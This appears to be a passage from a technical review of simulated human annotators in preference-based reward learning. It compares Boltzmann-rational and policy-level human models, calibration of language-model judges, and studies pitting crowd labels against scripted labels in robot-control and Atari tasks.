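Errors in the estimated state can build up over a conversation. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error after t steps is at most (1 − α^t)/(1 − α) times a limit on the error added at each step. With α = 0.8, the expected error never exceeds five times that limit. The guarantee requires α below 1, which means the hidden state must depend only weakly on its past. That seems doubtful for a user's intentions, which can stay the same throughout a conversation.

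### People with persistent habits

Boltzmann rationality treats a person's mistakes as independent of one another. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can take three routes to work and has taken the slightly longer route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model that includes the person's preference for a short walk still predicts the shortest route, B, on the fifth day, because earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

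Their alternative assumes that people choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and then stick to it. The probability of a policy π grows with its expected total reward J(π):

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Each observed action changes how probable each policy is. If all three routes were equally long, seeing the person take route A on four days would raise its predicted probability from one third to 91% under Laidlaw and Dragan's usual settings.

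In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The new model predicted them almost as well as a program trained on many other people's games, although it had to learn a player's habits from the current game alone, which lasted less than three minutes.

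Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the game's reward and left reward inference to future work. They expect better predictions to lead to better inferred rewards, but this may not happen. If a model can explain any repeated action as a habit, the action may provide less evidence of what the person wants.

Annotators have habits that can make them repeat the same error across comparisons. Suppose an annotator has a 27% chance of error and gives the same wrong answer to four similar questions. A learner that assumes independent errors calculates the probability that all four are wrong as 0.27⁴, or 0.5%, and treats the answers as strong evidence. If a single habit produced all four, that probability is 27%, and the answers provide no more evidence than one label. A simulated annotator with independent errors cannot expose this weakness.

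### Learning the bias from data

Instead of choosing a human model, the learner could try to infer people's biases along with their rewards. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann to explain why this is impossible without further assumptions. Any behaviour fits any reward function if the person could be planning in any way at all. For example, someone who walks to the shop may want to reach it and plan well, or want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible.

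Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that people plan fairly well or that the learner knows their rewards in some of the tasks. A neural network learns to predict a person's actions from a map and a reward function. The learner then searches for the rewards that make the network reproduce the observed behaviour.

In gridworlds, they simulated a perfect planner and five biased ones, each with and without random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward, averaged over the six planners, that an agent collected when it planned with the inferred reward function.

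| Learner | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the bias, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming either standard model, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a neural network. The table supports their conclusion only for people who made no random errors. For people who did, the exact calculation did far worse than the networks that learned the bias.

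The assumption that people plan fairly well was essential when no rewards were known. Shah and colleagues built in this assumption by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner. Without this step, the agent collected only 3% of the maximum reward.

Comparisons have the same identifiability problem. Xing proves that any reward function can explain a set of preference percentages if each pair may have its own bias towards one option. More labels or a larger reward model can't resolve this. Xing suggests that other measurements, such as response times, could help. If annotators judge only what they see, learning a bias may still be easier from comparisons than from demonstrations, because the learner does not need a neural network that imitates human planning.

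Learners can also use comparisons for which the true reward is known, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. This assumes that people apply an assigned reward the same way they apply their own values. The study could not test that assumption because its participants worked with assigned rewards throughout.

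## Testing a simulated annotator against real people

To find out whether a simulated annotator is realistic, an experimenter can give it questions that people have also answered, or train the same learner on both sets of labels. The possible tests are listed here from weakest to strongest:

| What should match | Human data needed |
|---|---|
| The answers (agreement rate) | One label per pair |
| The probability of each answer (calibration) | One label on each of many pairs |
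| Which pairs cause errors | Several labels per pair |
| Consistency on repeated questions | Repeated answers from the same person |
| The learning curve of a trained agent | A full training run with human labels |
| The ranking of training methods | A full run with human labels for every method |

The last two tests are the strongest because they check what experimenters want to predict. The others are still needed because an agent can learn equally well from two sets of labels that often disagree.

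### Agreement and calibration

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could be, because people contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits a simple model to people's choices between chatbot answers with and without personal information about the user. When people had a strong preference, the model predicted 72.8% of their choices, close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated them. A model can exceed the repeat rate, however, because both of a person's answers contain noise. If people depart from their usual preference 15% of the time, they repeat themselves about 74% of the time, but a program that always gave their usual preference would match 85% of their answers.

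The agreement rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A language-model judge in the same study matched about 58% of people's choices. It picked the answer with personal information in 67% of comparisons, while people picked it in 45%. A chatbot trained on this judge's labels would learn to bring up personal details more often than people want.

A simulator is calibrated if, across all pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, people prefer that answer 70% of the time. Calibration can improve while agreement stays the same. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) multiplied a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's log-odds by a constant, which is equivalent to changing β. The model still agreed with the majority on 80.7% of pairs, because rescaling never changes which answer the model rates as more likely to win. But the average gap between predicted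 and observed probabilities fell from 12.9 to 8.3 percentage points. The votes in this study came from Gemini playing different personas, because most datasets have too few human labels per pair.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) tests calibration against human choices. Language-model judges score chatbot answers, and each judge has a separate β for each of three collections of human votes. The resulting probabilities were approximately right for most combinations of judge and collection. This supports using the Bradley-Terry rule to turn a judge's scores into choices, provided β is fitted to the people and questions being simulated.

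Calibration only constrains averages. If the order of the answers is random, a simulator that gives every answer a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Pairs that the simulator rates at 70% may include some on which people split 90% to 10% and others on which they split evenly.

Improving agreement with individuals can make the overall distribution of answers less realistic. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three language models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines, based on six facts such as age and party. Rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals on one question but moved its distribution of answers further from the real one. Agreement rose because the predictions were more spread out,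 not because the errors were smaller. With the basic prompt, a simple statistical model using the same six facts agreed with people better than the language models did in four of six comparisons, so a language-model annotator should also have to beat such a baseline.

### What repeated labels reveal

Two simulated annotators can have the same error rate and still produce very different data. Suppose one annotator flips 25% of labels at random. Another follows the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1, and half its pairs have a reward gap of 3 while the other half have a gap of 0.2. The second annotator mislabels 4.7% of the pairs with the larger gap and 45.0% of those with the smaller gap, or about 25% overall.

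Two independent labels for the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong. For the annotator with random flips, this happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. For the Bradley-Terry annotator, it happens 91.0% of the time on pairs with a large gap and 50.5% on close pairs, or about 71% overall. In general, if the annotator picks one answer with probability P, two labels agree with probability

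$$P^2 + (1-P)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\,(P - \tfrac12)^2$$

For a given error rate, two labels of the same pair agree least often when the errors are spread evenly over all pairs, because agreement depends on the square of each pair's error probability. If the error rate is known to be 25%, labelling about 260 pairs twice gives an 80% chance of telling the two annotators apart.

With real people, the error rate is unknown, and an annotator who flips 18% of labels would also agree with itself about 71% of the time. Four labels per pair can separate the two explanations:

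| Annotator | Errors | Two labels agree | Four labels split 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% random flips | 25% | 62.5% | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| Bradley-Terry, gaps of 3 and 0.2 | 25% | 71% | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| 18% random flips | 18% | 71% | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Always wrong on a quarter of pairs | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last annotator is perfectly consistent, so repeated labels cannot distinguish it from one that is always right. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a realistic case in which someone always reads "helpful" as "informative" and so passes every consistency test, even if the experimenters meant something else. They suggest interviewing annotators or using statistical methods that detect when groups interpret a question differently.

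If the four labels come from different people, an even split may also mean that they want different things. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five designers rank AI-generated graphics, tests for this without repeated answers. If the raters share a weak common taste and differ only by random noise, their majority preferences should rarely form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Groups with unrelated tastes should produce more cycles than random rankings, which produce one about 7% of the time when five people rank three items. *TASTE* also compares the size of each majority with chance. This matters with so few raters, because five people choosing at random still produce an average majority of 69%.

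Simulated and human annotators can find the same texts difficult even when their rates of disagreement differ. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowdworkers agreed with doctoral students far less often than recent language models did, but both had trouble with the same ambiguous texts. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models, so error rates measured under one set of instructions may be wrong for another.

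### Human data for fitting a simulator

A few datasets have enough labels per pair to estimate how people's answers vary. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 annotators compared each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. MultiPref has four labels per pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers, so an experimenter can fit separate error rates for each group. After very long texts were removed, 26% of the individual labels were ties, which a simulator that always picks a winner cannot reproduce.

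The more labels a pair has, the more precisely the experimenter can estimate people's preference on it. When people are evenly divided, the standard error of the vote share is 10 percentage points with 25 labels, 25 points with four labels and 35 points with two. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) accepts comparisons with as few as two labels. Two labels are too few to measure the preference on a single pair, but many such pairs together show how often people agree. In one of the paper's datasets, the votes come from reward models, so a simulator fitted to them would imitate other simulators rather than people.

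Collecting more labels per pair usually means labelling fewer pairs. In *Judging with Confidence*, a model trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each predicted vote shares better than one trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. However, the training methods differed, and one label per pair cannot show how consistent annotators are.

Fitting parameters for individual annotators requires many labels from each person. *ResponseRank* groups labels by annotator before selecting a smaller sample, because sampling labels at random could leave some people with only one label. Repeated answers from the same person are even scarcer, and the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides only 75.

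### A crowd and a program train the same agents

Metcalf and colleagues ran the most thorough test of learning curves in robot control. Their human labels came from 2,033 people in 46 countries, who gave about 280,000 answers. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the learner received the majority label for 100 of those pairs. The agents trained for 500,000 steps and received their last labels at step 190,000. The table gives returns as a percentage of what a conventionally trained agent collected, averaged over ten runs. For the first-round rows, they trained separate agents on the first labels alone.

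| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels that matched | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Return after first round, human labels | 66% | 87% | 101% |
| Return after first round, synthetic labels | 54% | 69% | 96% |
| Return up to the last round, human labels | 59% | 56% | 40% |
| Return up to the last round, synthetic labels | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| Return after the last round, human labels | 61% | 80% | 53% |
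| Return after the last round, synthetic labels | 96% | 91% | 60% |

Human labels worked better at the very start, when the figure's movements were almost random. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because the crowd could declare a tie, while the program always picked a winner, even when the difference was meaningless. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the conventionally trained agent had also barely learned anything by then.

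The agents performed similarly even where the labels often differed. On the running task, the crowd and the program gave the same first-round label for only 58% of pairs. If the other 42% were random flips, the learner would have needed about 39 times as many labels to compensate. Most of the mismatches were therefore probably ties or close pairs, which affect the learned reward less. Choosing the 100 pairs on which the crowd agreed most did not reliably help. Compared with random selection, it lowered the return from 66% to 55% for standing and from 87% to 56% for walking, but raised it from 101% to 108% for running.

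The late gap is harder to explain. People agreed with each other more in the last round than in the first, with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. Agreement should have fallen if people could no longer tell the behaviours apart, as Metcalf and colleagues suggest. For standing, the task with the largest gap, the crowd's labels also matched the program's slightly more often towards the end. People may have agreed on a standard that the reward function does not contain, or small errors in the learned reward may have mattered more during the 310,000 steps without new labels. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

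### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared human and scripted labels across several learners. They argue that people judge a clip by its critical moments, so adding up rewards with equal weight misrepresents their choices. Their model predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t(A)\,r_t(A) - \sum_t w_t(B)\,r_t(B)\Big)$$

The reward $r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to moment t, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip. The weights in each clip add up to 1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both the rewards and the weights from the labels. B-Pref's myopic teacher also weights moments unequally, but only according to how late they come.

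Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at 99 of a clip's 100 moments and −10 at the other, when it falls. With equal weights, the clip scores 0.89, higher than a clip that earns 0.8 throughout. If the fall has a weight of 0.1 and the other moments share the remaining 0.9, the score drops to −0.1, below the second clip's 0.8. In a trained model, the weights rose sharply when a four-legged "ant" robot turned towards its goal in a maze or flipped over.

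The human and scripted teachers disagreed often on every type of task. In one pair, the scripted teacher preferred an ant that was closer to the goal, while the human teacher rejected it because it was lying on its back. The human teachers were the researchers, and they had written instructions to mark down a fallen ant even if it was nearer the goal, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions.

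The table compares three reward models: a standard one whose input is a single moment, one that uses an LSTM (an older type of network with memory), and Preference Transformer. Each score is the average over four datasets for one type of task, with eight runs per dataset.

| Task | Labels | Standard | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
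| Ant in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The standard and LSTM models scored higher with scripted labels than with human ones on all three types of task. For hopping and walking taken together, a researcher using scripted labels would have chosen the LSTM, which did much worse than Preference Transformer with human labels. This reversal comes entirely from the two hopping datasets, where scores varied greatly between runs. On the two walking datasets, the standard and LSTM models scored slightly higher on average with human labels than with scripted ones.

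Metcalf and colleagues used thousands of outsiders but only one learning method, so they could not test whether methods rank the same with real people as with simulated annotators. Kim and colleagues compared several methods but relied on labels from a few experts who had designed one of those methods. Metcalf and colleagues' majority votes are also much less noisy than ordinary preference data. If each person is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, the majority vote of 50 people is right more than 90% of the time. Neither study tested what happens when each label comes from one ordinary person.

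### Rankings with other annotators

For language models, AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.98 is the best-known evidence that a simulator can rank systems as people do. Later results in robot control are less consistent. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compares its own method with Preference Transformer combined with two reinforcement learning algorithms, IQL and CQL. The new method had the best average with both human and scripted labels. The CQL combination did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while the other two methods changed little. A researcher using only scripted labels would therefore have picked the right winner but underestimated the CQL combination.

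*Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides a broader test, with labels from about 100 crowdworkers who had no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The table gives average scores on nine hopping, walking and running datasets for IQL, CQL and a third algorithm, TD3BC. Each algorithm used either a simple reward model or a transformer similar to Preference Transformer.

| Reward model | Labels | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
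|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Scripted | 73.7 | 50.9 | 74.8 |
| Simple | Crowd | 73.3 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| Transformer | Scripted | 69.9 | 52.1 | 63.3 |
| Transformer | Crowd | 69.1 | 55.7 | 71.8 |

The source of the labels made little difference for IQL. With TD3BC, the simple reward model scored 11 points higher than the transformer when trained on scripted labels, but 20 points lower when trained on crowd labels. The best algorithm also changed with the source of the labels, whichever reward model was used. With only three runs per dataset, some of these differences are probably due to chance, but a drop from 74.8 to 51.9 is too large to ignore.

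These results also cast doubt on how far Kim and colleagues' findings generalise. Both studies used IQL. On four maze datasets with human labels, Kim and colleagues' standard reward model scored 20 and their Preference Transformer scored 49. On the same datasets with crowd labels, *Uni-RLHF*'s simple model scored 52 and its transformer model scored 51. Kim and colleagues' standard model may therefore have scored poorly because of its settings or the number of labels, not because such models generally fail to capture human judgement.

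In *Uni-RLHF*'s tests on five Atari games, agents trained on crowd labels outscored agents trained on scripted labels in every game, although three of the differences were small. In Breakout, the agent scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones. The researchers suggest that scripted labels are short-sighted, whereas people judge a clip with the whole game in mind. If so, scripted labels can make a method look worse than it would be with labels from people.

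However, the crowdworkers were trained with five worked examples for each task, and the researchers discarded labels from those who disagreed with experts too often. On a driving task, these steps raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Less carefully selected workers might have produced a larger difference between human and scripted labels.

The learning method can also cause a low score with human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reuses Kim and colleagues' human labels for hopping and walking. On one walking dataset, human labels lowered its method's score by 17 points but changed the scores of all three of Kim and colleagues' methods by less than 2. On the five datasets that did not involve walking, its method averaged 75.2 with scripted labels and 75.6 with human ones.

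*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tests ratings of single clips instead of comparisons. The simulated rater sorts clips into classes by their total reward, but the eight human raters often gave different ratings to clips with similar rewards, and they used between 4 and 12 classes. The new method, R4, still beat an earlier rating-based method with both simulated and human ratings, and agents trained with R4 did almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the simulator, because a random guess would rank two methods correctly half the time.
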